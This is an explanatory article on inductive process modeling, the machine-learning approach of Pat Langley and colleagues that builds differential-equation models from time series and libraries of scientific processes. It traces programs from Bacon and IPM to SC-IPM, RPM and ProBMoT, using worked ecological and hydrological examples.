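# Pat Langley's inductive process modeling and the case for communicable scientific models

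## What inductive process modeling is and how its models are written

Inductive process modeling is a branch of machine learning that builds models of systems that change over time, such as the plankton in a lake or the chemicals in a cell. A program receives a time series (measurements of one or more quantities at successive times) and a library of processes that scientists in the field already recognise, such as growth, decay or predation. It returns a model that explains the measurements as the result of some of those processes. The model amounts to a set of differential equations, which give the rate at which each quantity changes, with every term labelled by the process it represents.

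Pat Langley, who directs the Institute for the Study of Learning and Expertise in Palo Alto, California, has worked on AI and cognitive science for more than 40 years. The biographical note to his *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery* mentions his role in some of the first programs for scientific discovery and in the founding of the journal *Machine Learning* in 1986. Langley, Sánchez and colleagues (2002) named inductive process modeling in their paper *Inducing Process Models from Continuous Data*. Cerepnalkoski (2013) traces the idea to slightly earlier studies of population dynamics by Sašo Džeroski and Ljupčo Todorovski, two co-authors of the 2002 paper, who used the approach without naming it.

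### Discovery as search

The method rests on a view of discovery that Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, put forward in 1966. He saw looking for a scientific law as a search through a space of candidate laws, much as choosing a chess move is a search through possible continuations. Langley (2024), in *Integrated Systems for Computational Scientific Discovery*, describes a search that generates this space as it goes. It begins with a starting candidate, uses operators to turn one candidate into others, scores the results, and follows a rule for when to stop. Most such spaces are too big to search completely, so the search needs heuristics, rules of thumb that steer it toward promising candidates.

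Langley's early program Bacon (1981) shows that a simple method can do this. Bacon looks for algebraic laws by combining measured quantities into new terms until it finds one whose value stays constant. The University of Auckland lecture slides *Discovering Qualitative and Quantitative Laws* show the program working through data on four of Jupiter's moons, where d is a moon's distance from the planet and p is the time it takes to orbit.

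| Moon | d | p | d/p | d²/p | d³/p² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.67 | 1.77 | 3.20 | 18.15 | 58.15 |
| B | 8.67 | 3.57 | 2.43 | 21.04 | 51.06 |
| C | 14.00 | 7.16 | 1.96 | 27.40 | 53.61 |
| D | 24.67 | 16.69 | 1.48 | 36.46 | 53.89 |

Distance and period rise together, so Bacon forms their ratio, d/p. That ratio falls as distance rises, so Bacon multiplies it by distance to get d²/p. Because d²/p rises as d/p falls, Bacon multiplies these two terms to get d³/p², which stays between 51 and 58 while the distance more than quadruples. This is approximately Kepler's third law, and the program has to tolerate some error to stop there. For laws with more variables, Bacon works in stages. With the ideal gas law, it first finds that pressure times volume is constant when temperature and the amount of gas are fixed. It then treats that constant as a new quantity and looks for how it depends on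 temperature and amount.

Algebraic laws of this kind relate quantities to one another without describing how they change. Džeroski and Todorovski's LaGrange (1995) extended the search to differential equations, which it found from time series of several variables. It first estimated from the data how fast each variable was changing, then looked for equations connecting those rates to the variables. Cerepnalkoski points out that estimating rates from raw measurements introduces large errors and is very sensitive to noise. When two successive readings are close together, the difference between them may be mostly measurement error. A similarly named successor, LAGRAMGE (1997), let the user supply a grammar, a set of rules for building acceptable equations, so that knowledge of the field could start to shape the search.

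### Descriptive laws and explanatory models

Kepler's third law is descriptive, meaning that it summarises a regularity in data without giving a reason for it. An explanatory model accounts for a regularity in terms of underlying structures or processes, which often can't be observed directly. Both may have the same mathematical form.

The standard example comes from ecology. In 1925 and 1926 Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra published a pair of equations for predators and prey, which, as Gentleman (2002) recounts, they used to explain cycles in fish populations. Bridewell and Langley (2010), in *Two Kinds of Knowledge in Scientific Discovery*, write the equations like this:

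dp/dt = ap − bpn

dn/dt = εbpn − cn

Without labels, these equations describe two quantities, p and n, that could stand for anything. Bridewell and Langley then repeat them with labels. The term ap represents growth of the prey, both terms containing bpn represent predation, and cn represents death among the predators. The constant a is a growth rate, b an attack rate, c a death rate, and ε the efficiency with which predators turn food into more predators. The equations are unchanged, but they can now be read as claims about animals. Bridewell and Langley hold that a descriptive model explains nothing until it is connected to theoretical concepts in this way.

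In inductive process modeling, the labels on terms come from the library. Its entry for "predation" specifies a mathematical form, the kinds of thing that can take part, and limits on the parameters. A term can be called "predation" only if it meets those conditions, whereas a comment added afterwards could give that name to any term.

### The task

Langley and colleagues presented the construction of process models from continuous data as a new research problem for machine learning, one that existing methods solved only in part. Bridewell and Langley, who credit the task to that paper, state it as four inputs and one output:

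- Given: generic entities, which are kinds of thing (predator, prey, nutrient) with the properties that matter to the behaviour under study.
- Given: generic processes, which specify causal relations among entities in a general mathematical form.
- Given: the particular entities present in the system.
- Given: observations of those entities' continuous properties as they change over time.
- Find: a quantitative process model that, from initial values for the modelled variables and the values of any outside influences, "explains the observed data and predicts unseen data accurately".

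The last line sets two standards of success, prediction and explanation. Prediction is easier to measure, because one can run the model forward and compare its trajectory with the measurements, for instance by the mean squared error. This test is demanding because the model receives only the starting values and the outside influences, so an early mistake can carry through the rest of the run. Explanation has no such score. A model counts as an explanation because it consists of processes from the library, so the quality of the explanation is limited by the quality of the library.

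The inputs have varied somewhat. The 2002 work assumed measurements for every variable in the model. A later definition, which Cerepnalkoski takes from a 2008 paper by Bridewell and colleagues, also allows unmeasured variables and adds explicit constraints on which processes may relate which variables.

The philosopher of science Nancy Cartwright rejects what she calls the vending machine view of theories, in which one feeds in a request and a finished model drops out. She holds that theory helps scientists build models but doesn't generate them, which is an objection to inductive process modeling as a whole. Bridewell and Langley answer that theory can generate models, and they point to programs that had already built qualitative models from a theory of a domain and a description of a physical structure. Their answer seems right, but it shows only that a machine can assemble models once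 somebody has put the theory into suitable pieces. Cartwright could still say that much of the scientific work lies in dividing the theory into those pieces.

### How a process model is written

The notion of a process comes largely from Kenneth Forbus's qualitative process theory (1984), a framework for reasoning about physical systems without exact numbers. In Forbus's theory, a process such as heat flow changes the quantities of parts of a system. Langley and Arvay (2015), in *Heuristic Induction of Rate-Based Process Models*, say that their notation borrows heavily from this theory and spell out the correspondence. Each of their processes has a rate, the speed at which it runs. The formula for the rate corresponds to what Forbus called indirect influences, the quantities that make the process run faster or slower. The equations linking the rate to the changes it causes correspond to direct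 influences. Langley and Arvay's main addition is numbers, and they allow each process only one rate where Forbus allowed several, but the two schemes are otherwise very similar.

Their worked example is a model of two protozoa, the predator Nasutum and its prey Aurelia, which a program called RPM found from 26 published measurements. Let N stand for the amount of Nasutum, A for the amount of Aurelia and r for the rate of a process. The model has three processes:

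| Process | Rate r | Contribution to dA/dt | Contribution to dN/dt |
|---|---|---|---|
| exponential change [Aurelia] | A | 0.75 r | none |
| exponential change [Nasutum] | N | none | −0.57 r |
| Holling predation [Nasutum, Aurelia] | N × A | −0.011 r | 0.0024 r |

The entities in this model are the two species. An entity is a thing in the modelled system together with its variables, which change as the model runs, and its parameters, which stay fixed. Each species here has only one variable, its population, so entity and variable are hard to tell apart. The distinction is useful in bigger models. *A Method for Representing and Developing Process Models*, by Borrett, Bridewell and colleagues, gives the example of the nematodes in a soil, which are one entity with two variables, their total carbon and their number.

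RPM received only two generic processes, one for exponential growth or loss and one for predation. A generic process is a template with roles for entities to fill and parameters that still need values, usually within set limits. The predation template has roles for a predator and a prey, and it requires the predator's coefficient to be positive and the prey's to be negative. Once particular entities fill the roles, the template becomes a process instance. The finished model uses the growth-or-loss template twice, once for each species. The coefficient is positive for Aurelia, the prey, whose population grows, and negative for Nasutum, the predator, whose population declines without food.

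A model's structure is its choice of processes and entities, before any parameter has a value. If Nasutum can only be a predator and Aurelia only prey, the two templates yield three process instances. Each can be included or left out, which gives eight possible structures, counting the empty one. Every additional instance doubles the number, so twenty instances would give over a million.

To get ordinary differential equations out of the model, add up each of the last two columns of the table:

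dA/dt = 0.75A − 0.011NA

dN/dt = −0.57N + 0.0024NA

The signs match those of the parameters Langley and Arvay give, which are 0.75 and −0.57 for the two exponential processes, and −0.011 for Aurelia and 0.0024 for Nasutum in the predation process. They also make biological sense, since predation reduces the number of prey and increases the number of predators.

Suppose there are 200 Aurelia and 50 Nasutum, in the units of the data. Growth adds 0.75 × 200 = 150 Aurelia per unit of time. The rate of predation is 50 × 200 = 10,000, which removes 0.011 × 10,000 = 110 Aurelia, so their population grows by 40 per unit of time. Nasutum, the predator, loses 0.57 × 50 = 28.5 and gains 0.0024 × 10,000 = 24 from predation, so its population falls by 4.5 per unit of time.

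The two populations hold steady only when both sums are zero. If both species are present, dividing the second equation by N gives A = 0.57/0.0024 = 237.5, and dividing the first by A gives N = 0.75/0.011, or about 68. The steady number of prey therefore depends only on the predator's rates of loss and gain, while the steady number of predators depends only on the prey's rates. This is why, at 200 prey and 50 predators, the predators decline and the prey increase. There are fewer than the 237.5 prey needed to maintain the predators, and fewer than the 68 predators needed to stop the prey from growing.

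This example uses a deliberately narrow version of the notation. Langley and Arvay require every variable in a rate formula to be one that the process also changes, and they exclude rate formulas that have their own parameters. Borrett and colleagues use a broader version, in which a process can have conditions that switch it on and off, so that photosynthesis runs only when there is light. Each variable also has a rule for combining the effects of several processes, which may be multiplication instead of addition.

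### What the process form adds to the equations

Todorovski (2011), in *Inductive Process Modeling*, describes process models as differential equations with an explanatory layer, because the equations alone leave processes and entities implicit. The table above shows that layer by listing the processes as rows and the equations as columns. Someone who has only the equations can't see how their terms are grouped into processes.

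The third row is the important one for a biologist. The bare equations contain the terms −0.011NA and 0.0024NA. An ecologist would guess that the two belong together, but the mathematics doesn't require it. One could delete the first and keep the second, giving a model in which Nasutum multiply by eating Aurelia but no Aurelia die from being eaten. In the process model, both terms belong to a single activity, predation, so they are added or removed together. Without predation, Aurelia grow without limit at a rate of 0.75 and Nasutum die off at a rate of 0.57.

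Replacing a process works the same way. In this model, each predator's catch grows in proportion to the number of prey, without limit. Real predators need time to handle what they catch, so the library that Bridewell and Langley print has a second form of predation, in which the product of the two populations is divided by a quantity that grows with the number of prey. This makes each predator's catch level off. Making this change in the bare equations means replacing a term in each equation and checking that the parameters match, while in a process model it means replacing one process with another. The narrow notation of 2015 does not allow this replacement because the new rate contains parameters.

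Keeping the two terms together also gives the ratio of their coefficients a meaning. Dividing 0.0024 by 0.011 gives about 0.22, so the model implies roughly one new Nasutum for every four or five Aurelia eaten. A biologist can compare that figure with what is known about how the animals feed.

"Exponential change" in Aurelia is a net figure, so the model can't separate births from deaths that have nothing to do with Nasutum. Naming a process also doesn't show that it took place. Borrett and colleagues warn that very different models can produce similar behaviour, so accuracy alone is not enough reason to choose one. Nobody doubts that Nasutum eats Aurelia, but in a system where the processes themselves are in question, a good fit to the data would not show that the model had named the right ones.

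## Building and testing whole models: the IPM program and its use on ecosystems

IPM, the early program for inductive process modeling, builds every model structure that the library and the user's limits allow, looks for the best parameters for each one, and compares the results. Čerepnalkoski (2013), in *Process-Based Models of Dynamical Systems*, divides this procedure into three stages, following the 2008 account in *Machine Learning* by Will Bridewell, Langley, Todorovski and Džeroski.

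### How IPM builds and fits a model

IPM first fills the roles of each generic process in every way the variables' types allow. For example, a generic process for death might have a role that accepts either phytoplankton (microscopic drifting algae) or zooplankton (the small animals that eat them). In a system with one of each, IPM would create two process instances, death of phytoplankton and death of zooplankton. It wouldn't create one for death of a nutrient, because a nutrient has the wrong type.

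The program then forms every combination of these instances and discards those that break the user's constraints. The user can set a maximum number of processes and list generic processes that every model must include. A maximum of five processes, for example, cuts the million or so combinations of twenty instances to 21,700.

For each remaining structure, IPM picks starting values for the parameters, simulates the model, and measures how far the simulated curves lie from the data. It then improves the values by gradient descent, which calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the error and adjusts the parameters to reduce it. IPM's fitting routine, ALG-717, also accounts for how the slope of the error changes. The program simulates the model again after each adjustment and stops when no small change reduces the error. After fitting every structure, IPM can rank them by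 error.

To simulate a model, IPM first adds up the processes' contributions to get a system of equations, and puts any algebraic equations in causal order so that it computes a growth rate before the growth that depends on it. A standard differential equation solver then calculates how the variables change over time.

Gradient descent may stop before it reaches the best parameter values. Predator and prey populations, for example, often rise and fall in cycles. If the simulated cycles are much shorter than the real ones, lengthening them a little can worsen the fit, even when lengthening them further would improve it. The usual remedy is to repeat the search from several random sets of starting values and keep the best result. This makes a good fit more likely but doesn't guarantee one, so a structure with the right processes can still rank low because the program didn't find its best parameters.

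### Variables that nobody measured

Simulating the whole model takes a lot of computation, but it allows IPM to work with incomplete measurements. LaGrange, which works from estimated rates of change, needs measurements of every variable in an equation. A simulation calculates how every variable changes over time from the starting values and outside influences, and IPM scores only the curves for which it has data. The starting value of an unmeasured variable must also be supplied or estimated.

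An unmeasured variable still affects the score through the variables it influences. In the model of the predator Nasutum and its prey Aurelia, for example, if nobody had counted the predators, the Aurelia counts would still contain some information about them, because Aurelia decline when there are many Nasutum.

That information is limited, however, because the equation for Aurelia depends on Nasutum only through the number of predators multiplied by 0.011. If there were twice as many Nasutum and the coefficient were half as large, the curve for Aurelia would be the same, but the model would imply 0.44 new Nasutum for each Aurelia eaten instead of 0.22. The Aurelia data could not show which figure was right. Narrower parameter limits in the library could, but the choice would then be based on the library rather than the measurements.

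### Conditions, overfitting and the Space Station batteries

In 2003, Langley's group tackled the problems of handling unobservable variables, finding the numeric conditions that switch processes on and off, and avoiding overfitting. An overfitted model matches accidents of the data used to build it, such as measurement errors, and then predicts new data badly.

Ranking models by error encourages overfitting. Adding a process to a structure rarely worsens the best fit, because the program can usually set the new coefficient close to zero and get the smaller model back. If the new process happens to match noise in the data, the error falls and the larger model ranks higher. This is especially harmful when the aim is explanation, because the model may include a process that plays no part in the system.

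The group reported experiments in which its responses to all three problems worked as intended. It then used the extended method to explain and predict measurements from batteries on the International Space Station. These batteries charge while the station's solar panels are in sunlight and discharge while the station is in the Earth's shadow, so processes that switch on and off suit a model of them.

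Two years later, Bridewell, Asadi and colleagues returned to the problem in *Reducing Overfitting in Process Model Induction* (2005). A common way to reduce overfitting in machine learning is to build many models and average their predictions, so that errors peculiar to one model tend to cancel out. But averaging ten process models leaves a scientist with ten lists of processes and no single explanation. Langley and Arvay credit the 2005 work with combining models without losing interpretability.

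Langley and Arvay also cite the 2008 paper in *Machine Learning* for an application to hydrology, the study of water and its movement. Experts and a program of this kind can each supply part of a model, as in a hydrological task from the Jožef Stefan Institute in Ljubljana, where Džeroski works. The task, described on the institute's *Data sets* page, is to model the water level in Ringkøbing fjord, a shallow estuary on the west coast of Denmark. Wind causes large short-term changes in the level at the gate between the estuary and the North Sea. Experts specified part of the model's structure and left the rest for the institute's own modelling framework to fill in.

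### The Ross Sea model

A much larger example came from the Ross Sea, off Antarctica. Borrett and colleagues started from an existing ecosystem model, a Fortran program coupled to a model of the ocean's temperature, salinity and currents. They kept only the activity near the surface and treated two kinds of phytoplankton as one. This left five variables, each with its own differential equation: phytoplankton (P), zooplankton (Z), detritus (dead organic particles), nitrate and iron. Light and water temperature were outside influences.

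The equation for phytoplankton is:

dP/dt = ((1 − e)μ − x − ω)P − gZ

Here μ is the growth rate, e the share of new growth that the cells release into the water, x the death rate, ω the sinking rate, and g the rate at which each unit of zooplankton grazes. Borrett and colleagues multiplied out the brackets to get one term for each activity:

| Term | Activity |
|---|---|
| μP | growth |
| −eμP | exudation (release of material by the cells) |
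| −xP | death |
| −ωP | sinking |
| −gZ | grazing |

These five terms don't represent five independent processes, because exudation and nutrient uptake both depend on growth. The exudation term contains μP, the amount of new growth, so exudation is always a fixed proportion of growth and stops when growth stops. Nutrient uptake is also proportional to growth, since it appears in the equations for nitrate and iron as μP multiplied by a constant.

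Borrett and colleagues therefore put all of this into one growth process, which adds (1 − e)μP to the phytoplankton and removes nitrate and iron in proportion to μP. Growth then cannot be included without the nutrients it uses up. However, exudation no longer appears in the model under its own name, although the notation is meant to make such activities visible. Borrett and colleagues also describe an alternative that stores the amount of new growth as a separate variable, which independent processes for exudation and uptake can use. This restores the names, but a search that can combine processes freely might then include exudation without the growth it depends on.

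The grazing rate g raised a different problem. One process calculates it and another uses it, but processes in this notation can share a variable only if it belongs to an entity. The grazing rate depends on both phytoplankton and zooplankton, so it doesn't clearly belong to either. Borrett and colleagues assigned it, for the time being, to an entity called Environment, together with light and water temperature. Although the notation is close to the way ecologists talk, this placement came from the program's rules, and a biologist would hardly describe grazing as a property of the environment.

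The model, by contrast, splits the growth rate μ into several small processes. It adjusts the maximum growth rate for temperature and multiplies the result by the smallest of three limits, for light, nitrate and iron. The nitrate limit, for example, is N/(N + k), where N is the nitrate concentration and k is the concentration at which the limit equals one half. Because each limit has its own process, a modeller can change one without changing the rest of the model, for instance by replacing the light formula with one that leaves out the harm done by very strong light.

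Borrett and colleagues count 11 generic processes in their library, although the printed version lists ten. The complete model has 13 process instances, and the five equations show how the ten printed templates produce them:

| Generic process | Instances in the model |
|---|---|
| growth | phytoplankton, using nitrate and iron |
| death | phytoplankton; zooplankton |
| grazing | zooplankton on phytoplankton |
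| respiration | zooplankton |
| remineralization (decay that releases nutrients) | detritus, releasing iron |
| sinking | phytoplankton; detritus |
| growth rate | phytoplankton |
| light limitation | phytoplankton |
| nutrient limitation | nitrate; iron |
| grazing rate | zooplankton on phytoplankton |

The translation makes some scientific questions easy to pose. Other research had suggested that zooplankton may matter little in the Ross Sea. To test this, a modeller can remove zooplankton and the four processes that need them (their death, grazing, respiration and the grazing rate), then compare the remaining nine-process model with the original. To separate the two kinds of phytoplankton again, the modeller creates two entities from the same template and gives each its own processes.

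Borrett and colleagues say that a search of their library would yield the original model and subsets of it, but the printed library allows slightly more. Its template for remineralization accepts any nutrient, so a search could also produce models in which detritus releases nitrate. The original model leaves this process out because nitrate inputs are insignificant during the growing season. Whether including it is a mistake or a hypothesis worth testing depends on the season the data cover.

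Borrett and colleagues did all of this translation by hand. They left automatic model building to other papers and printed their model with symbols in place of parameter values. They showed that the notation can express a realistic ecosystem model, which is a necessary step, but they didn't show that a program could find that model from measurements.

This model would be hard to find because only phytoplankton and nitrate are listed as observed, which leaves zooplankton, detritus and iron unmeasured. The program would have to infer the parameters of grazing, respiration and decay from the two observed variables, with the same kind of ambiguity that arises when the predator Nasutum is not counted.

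### What programs did with ecosystem data

*Discovering Ecosystem Models from Time-Series Data* (George, Saito and colleagues, 2003) uses IPM to build ecosystem models from two Earth science data sets. Arrigo, a co-author of the original Ross Sea model, also worked on this study. The paper compares IPM with autoregression, a conventional method that predicts a variable from its own earlier values and those of other variables. Autoregression needs no library, but its output contains no processes, so it is a useful check on whether IPM's explanations come with a loss of accuracy.

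In 2006, Asgharbeygi and colleagues used a modified version of the Ross Sea model for a different task, revising an existing model. Ecologists seldom start from nothing and often have a model they partly trust. Borrett and colleagues describe how revision works in Prometheus, a modelling environment they were developing. The user specifies which processes the program may add or delete and which parameters it may change, and the program searches for a better model within those limits. The result is easy to check because a scientist who knows the old model has to judge only the changes.

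Other researchers also modeled the Ross Sea. Džeroski reports in *Artificial Intelligence for Science* that an environmental engineer built an extensive library for aquatic ecosystems, which was used to model the Ross Sea, Lake Bled in Slovenia and Lake Kasumigaura in Japan. Reuse matters to the case for the method because writing a library takes a lot of expert work, and a library that worked for only one lake would save little effort over writing the model by hand.

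### ProBMoT

The Slovenian group's successor to these programs is ProBMoT, the Process-Based Modelling Tool, which Čerepnalkoski presented in his doctoral thesis. Like IPM, it generates whole model structures, fits each one by simulation and ranks them by error. It differs mainly in letting the user specify more in advance. The user describes the system as an incomplete model, fixing the processes or parameters that are already known, and ProBMoT generates every structure that would complete it. The user can also define how measurements relate to the model's variables. For example, if an instrument records two kinds of algae together, the program can compare the reading with the sum of the two corresponding variables.

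ProBMoT also allows compartments, which are parts of a system with their own entities and processes. Čerepnalkoski's example is a lake with a warm upper layer and a dark lower layer. Phytoplankton grow in the upper layer and only decay in the lower one, and a mixing process connects the two. The lower layer has a volume of 20 million units and the upper layer 6 million, so the same flow of water between them changes the concentration in the upper layer more than three times as fast. To express this without compartments, a model has to list all the entities together and distinguish them by name.

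ProBMoT also changed the search for parameters. IPM used a local method, which improves its starting values step by step and can get stuck. ProBMoT added global methods, which explore the range of possible values more widely. Čerepnalkoski compared a local method, ALG-717, restarted from random points, with a global method based on how ants follow one another's trails. He gave the two a comparable number of attempts and tested them on models of phytoplankton in four aquatic ecosystems. He compared the best model each method found, the overall errors across all models, and the errors for each structure, and concluded that the global method was better.

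This result casts some doubt on how earlier programs ranked their models. If a local method fits one structure well and another badly, their order reflects the quality of the fitting as well as that of the models. Langley has pointed out the same weakness. The *Preface* to a volume on computational scientific discovery (Džeroski, Choi and colleagues, 2026) summarises a chapter in which he reviews two decades of work on process models and describes IPM as limited in both reliability and the size of problem it could handle.

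ProBMoT has also been extended from lakes to whole catchments, the areas of land that drain into a river. In *Automated catchment scale modelling of hydrological phenomena and water quality*, Škerjanec (2022) applied it to the catchment of the Quarteira River in southern Portugal, which covers about 315 square kilometres. Hydrologists have several competing formulas for many of the processes in a catchment. Škerjanec's library included two for evapotranspiration (the water that soil and plants lose to the air), two for the sediment that rain washes away, and two for nutrients from urban land. ProBMoT generated the alternative models, fitted them to data, and ranked them by root mean square error, a measure of the typical distance between model and data, so Škerjanec did not have to choose among the formulas beforehand.

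The terrain divides naturally into five smaller catchments, but only one measuring station, at the outlet, provided data for fitting the model. Škerjanec therefore used just two compartments, one for a depression that contributes no surface runoff and one for the rest, and divided each by land use.

How readily rain runs off depends on how wet the soil already is, but ProBMoT's notation has no if-then statements to express this as a rule. Škerjanec instead used a smooth curve, of the same form as the nutrient limits in the Ross Sea model, in which runoff potential rises with the rainfall of the previous five days and gradually levels off. Škerjanec chose this formula because the software could express it rather than for hydrological reasons, much as the software's limits determined where the grazing rate went in the Ross Sea model.

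The results for the yearly water balance, sediment and nutrients agreed with earlier research on the river. Their accuracy was comparable to or better than that of SWAT, an established catchment model. A chapter by Radinja, Atanasova, Džeroski and Škerjanec in the 2026 volume also studies the Quarteira. Džeroski, Choi and colleagues summarise its finding more strongly, saying that exploring alternative formulas outperformed fixed, traditional approaches. Part of that advantage is expected, because a program that can choose among several formulas should fit the data at least as well as one restricted to a single formula from the same set, provided that it estimates the parameters equally well. The comparison with SWAT is more informative because SWAT is not one of ProBMoT's own candidate models.

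The same chapter describes an urban catchment in Ljubljana, where ProBMoT generated models of how rainfall becomes runoff. The researchers used these models to help design measures for controlling stormwater under different hydrological scenarios. Such models must do more than match past measurements, since a planner may need to predict the effects of a storm heavier than any in the data, or of a change to the drainage system. If a model's processes are named, the planner can see which part of the system a proposed measure would alter, but the forecast depends on those processes behaving the same way under the new conditions.

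## How later programs made the search smaller and faster

IPM's developers spent the following decade trying to fix two faults. Some of the models that fitted the data best made no scientific sense, and the search was so slow that it was practical only for small systems.

The nonsensical models surprised Bridewell and Langley, who had expected the library to exclude them because it contains only processes that scientists recognise. But a model can combine recognised processes in ways that make no sense. It might contain two rival formulas for the same predation, for example, or predators that never die. Bridewell and Langley examined the models that IPM had built for the predator Nasutum and its prey Aurelia, and found that every one either combined mutually exclusive processes or lacked a process that experts consider necessary. These models also fitted the data better than plausible ones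 did, so ranking by error put them at the top.

Langley and Arvay put simulation at 99.99 percent of the total computing time in most runs. Fitting one structure from one set of starting values often took hundreds of rounds of simulation and adjustment. Ten sets of starting values were sometimes enough, but informal experiments suggested that some cases needed more than a hundred. With 200 rounds for each of 100 sets, a search through 1,000 structures would require 20 million simulations, and the number of structures doubles with every optional process instance.

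IPM offered a shortcut called beam search, which keeps only the few best models found so far and tries adding processes to those. This works less well than one might hope because a small change to a nonlinear model can change its behaviour drastically, so a model's current fit is a poor guide to how well it will fit once another process is added. Beam search also doesn't exclude implausible models.

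### Rules for combining processes

The first improvement gave the program knowledge about which processes belong together. Todorovski, Bridewell and colleagues (2005), in *Inducing Hierarchical Process Models in Dynamic Domains*, arranged the library as a hierarchy and built a program, HIPM, to search it. A hierarchy can group alternative formulas, of which a model uses only one, and can specify the component processes that a process needs.

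Bridewell and Langley summarise eight trials of this program. The restrictions reduced the search in every trial and kept out implausible models, and in five trials they also made the best model more accurate. Some trials used synthetic data generated from a known model with four entities and nine processes. In these trials, the restrictions reduced the search at least sevenfold and improved predictions on separate test data. The program recovered the original structure in most of them and was off by one process in the rest.

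With real measurements, the search shrank by a factor of 7 to 19, but the effect on accuracy varied. For phytoplankton in the Ross Sea, r² (the share of the variation in the data that a model accounts for) rose by 0.06 to 0.16. For Nasutum and Aurelia, it fell by more than 0.2. Bridewell and Langley suspected that the library lacked the right formulas or set its parameter limits too tightly, and later studies suggested that the limits were the problem. This fault in the library had not shown up with IPM because IPM could combine processes in ways that no biologist would accept.

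A few rules greatly reduced the number of candidate models for Ringkøbing fjord, the Danish estuary mentioned earlier. The data covered about a year of hourly water levels, plus the level of the open sea, the inflow of fresh water, the wind, and the number of open gate segments. IPM had a partial model and 16 generic processes to explain the effects of the gate and the wind. These allowed more than 65,000 model structures, enough for several days of computing. The researchers then specified that certain wind processes could not appear together, which left 1,280 structures.

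Such rules could have excluded the most accurate models too. To check, the researchers compared IPM's best model with one from LAGRAMGE, an equation-finding program that had searched a larger space. IPM's model had a slightly smaller typical error (0.052 against 0.059) but a slightly lower r² (0.421 against 0.434). The comparison is rough because IPM used only the first half of the data for fitting, while LAGRAMGE used all of it. Still, the results give no sign that the rules did much harm.

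HIPM's successor, SC-IPM, lets scientists write such rules as separate statements. There are four types:

- Necessary: the model must include at least one instance of a given process.
- Always-together: the model must include all of a group of processes or none of them.
- At-most-one: the model may include no more than one of a group.
- Exactly-one: the model must include one of a group and no others.

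Suppose a library has three formulas for the growth of phytoplankton: exponential growth, logistic growth (which slows as the population becomes crowded) and growth limited by nutrients. Without a rule, a program can include or omit each formula, giving eight combinations for one species and 64 for two. An exactly-one rule for each species reduces these to three and nine. An always-together rule can then tie nutrient-limited growth to the uptake of the nutrient. Borrett and colleagues had enforced the same link in their Ross Sea model by combining both activities in a single process, which lost some detail that a rule would have preserved.

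SC-IPM turns the rules into a logical formula in which each process instance is either present or absent, and uses a standard solver to find combinations that satisfy it. It starts from a small structure that satisfies every rule and adds optional processes one at a time. Checking a structure against the rules is fast because it requires no simulation. A rule about behaviour, such as a requirement that the populations oscillate, would take far longer to check because the program would first have to fit and simulate a model.

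A person still has to write the rules, and scientists often leave such knowledge unstated. So Bridewell and Todorovski (2007), in *Learning Declarative Bias*, had a program learn rules from the results of earlier searches and apply them to related tasks. Todorovski, Bridewell and Langley (2012), in *Discovering Constraints for Inductive Process Modeling*, describe a version that takes models already ranked by error and looks for combinations of processes that distinguish the accurate ones. On synthetic data, it reconstructed known rules. On natural data, rules learned from one modelling task considerably reduced the search in another task from the same field, while keeping the most accurate models.

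Learned rules are better at reducing the search than at preventing nonsensical models. The program learns them from the same error scores that had sometimes ranked nonsensical models first, so if an implausible combination happens to fit well in the first task, the program may learn to prefer it in the next. An expert would have to inspect the rules before relying on them, although a short list of rules is easier to inspect than thousands of models.

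### RPM: regression in place of simulation

Rules reduce the number of structures, but SC-IPM still had to fit each remaining one by repeated simulation. Langley and Arvay's RPM (2015), which produced the protozoa model described earlier, avoids simulation during the search. It also builds the model one equation at a time, so it can reject a bad equation without completing the model around it. The procedure has five steps:

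1. Estimate how fast each variable is changing. At each time, RPM averages the change since the previous reading and the change to the next one. If three successive counts of Aurelia were 180, 200 and 230, the estimate for the middle one would be (20 + 30)/2 = 25 per interval.
2. Calculate the rate of every process instance from the data at each time. For predation, this means multiplying the two populations.
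3. Find an equation for one variable. RPM uses linear regression, a standard statistical method, to find the coefficients with which the process rates best match the estimated changes. It tries each relevant process alone. If no equation reaches an r² that the user has set as the threshold, it tries pairs, then triples, up to a maximum size.
4. Check the signs. If predation came out as increasing the prey, for example, RPM would reject the equation, however well it fitted.
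5. Carry the chosen processes into later equations. If predation is part of the equation for Aurelia, it must also be part of the one for Nasutum. RPM turns next to the variable that takes part in the most processes already chosen, because more of its equation is settled.

Regression is much faster because the only unknowns are the coefficients, and each one multiplies a column of known numbers. A direct calculation therefore gives the best values, with no starting values to guess and no risk of stopping at a local optimum.

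RPM also keeps some of the earlier programs' limits on which formulas can be combined. It groups rival formulas by type and allows only one formula of each type for the same organisms. The sign check matters most when the user hasn't specified which species eats which. RPM then finds two equations that fit equally well, one for each direction of predation, and only one has coefficients with the right signs.

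### What RPM could do

On the 26 measurements of the two protozoa, RPM's equations had an r² of 0.84 for Aurelia and 0.71 for Nasutum. These scores measure how well the equations match the estimated rates of change, which is an easier test than running the model forward from the initial populations. When Langley and Arvay did run it forward, the simulated populations rose and fell much as the real ones had, but their peaks and troughs came at slightly different times. They suggest that anyone who needs a closer match could use RPM's coefficients as starting values for the older fitting method. RPM found the same model when they added eight irrelevant generic processes with different rate formulas.

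Noise was a greater difficulty, as it had been for LaGrange, because both programs work from estimated rates of change. When Langley and Arvay added 5 percent noise to synthetic data from a predator-prey system, the best r² for any rate of change was only 0.28, and RPM could identify only some of the correct equations. They then smoothed the data with locally weighted regression, which replaces each reading with an estimate based on nearby readings. With smoothing, RPM found every equation, even with 10 percent noise and the irrelevant processes included. Smoothing could also flatten a real but brief change, so the method depends on measurements that are frequent compared with the changes of interest.

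The largest test was a synthetic food chain of 20 species, in which each species eats the one below it. Two generic processes, for predation and for exponential growth or loss, produced 400 process instances. The number of subsets of 400 instances has 121 digits. RPM found the correct structure from 236 noise-free samples after considering 1,483 equations. Most of this reduction came from treating each species separately. Only 39 of the 400 instances affect a given species, which gives 780 equations with one or two terms, or 15,600 for all 20 species. Carrying processes forward and choosing the order of the variables accounted for the rest, roughly a further tenfold reduction.

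RPM's search stays small only if each species interacts with just a few others. In a food web where most species ate several others, the equations would have more terms, and RPM would have to try far more combinations to find the first few equations.

Langley and Arvay also compared RPM with SC-IPM, using 100 synthetic observations of a three-species food chain. SC-IPM examined 600 structures, with between 10 and 150 restarts for each. RPM fitted 21 equations and was more than 83,000 times faster than even the quickest SC-IPM runs. It reliably found very accurate models, which SC-IPM rarely matched even with the most restarts. Having fewer candidates to fit explains only a factor of about 29, so most of the speedup must have come from replacing simulation with regression, which made each candidate thousands of times faster to fit.

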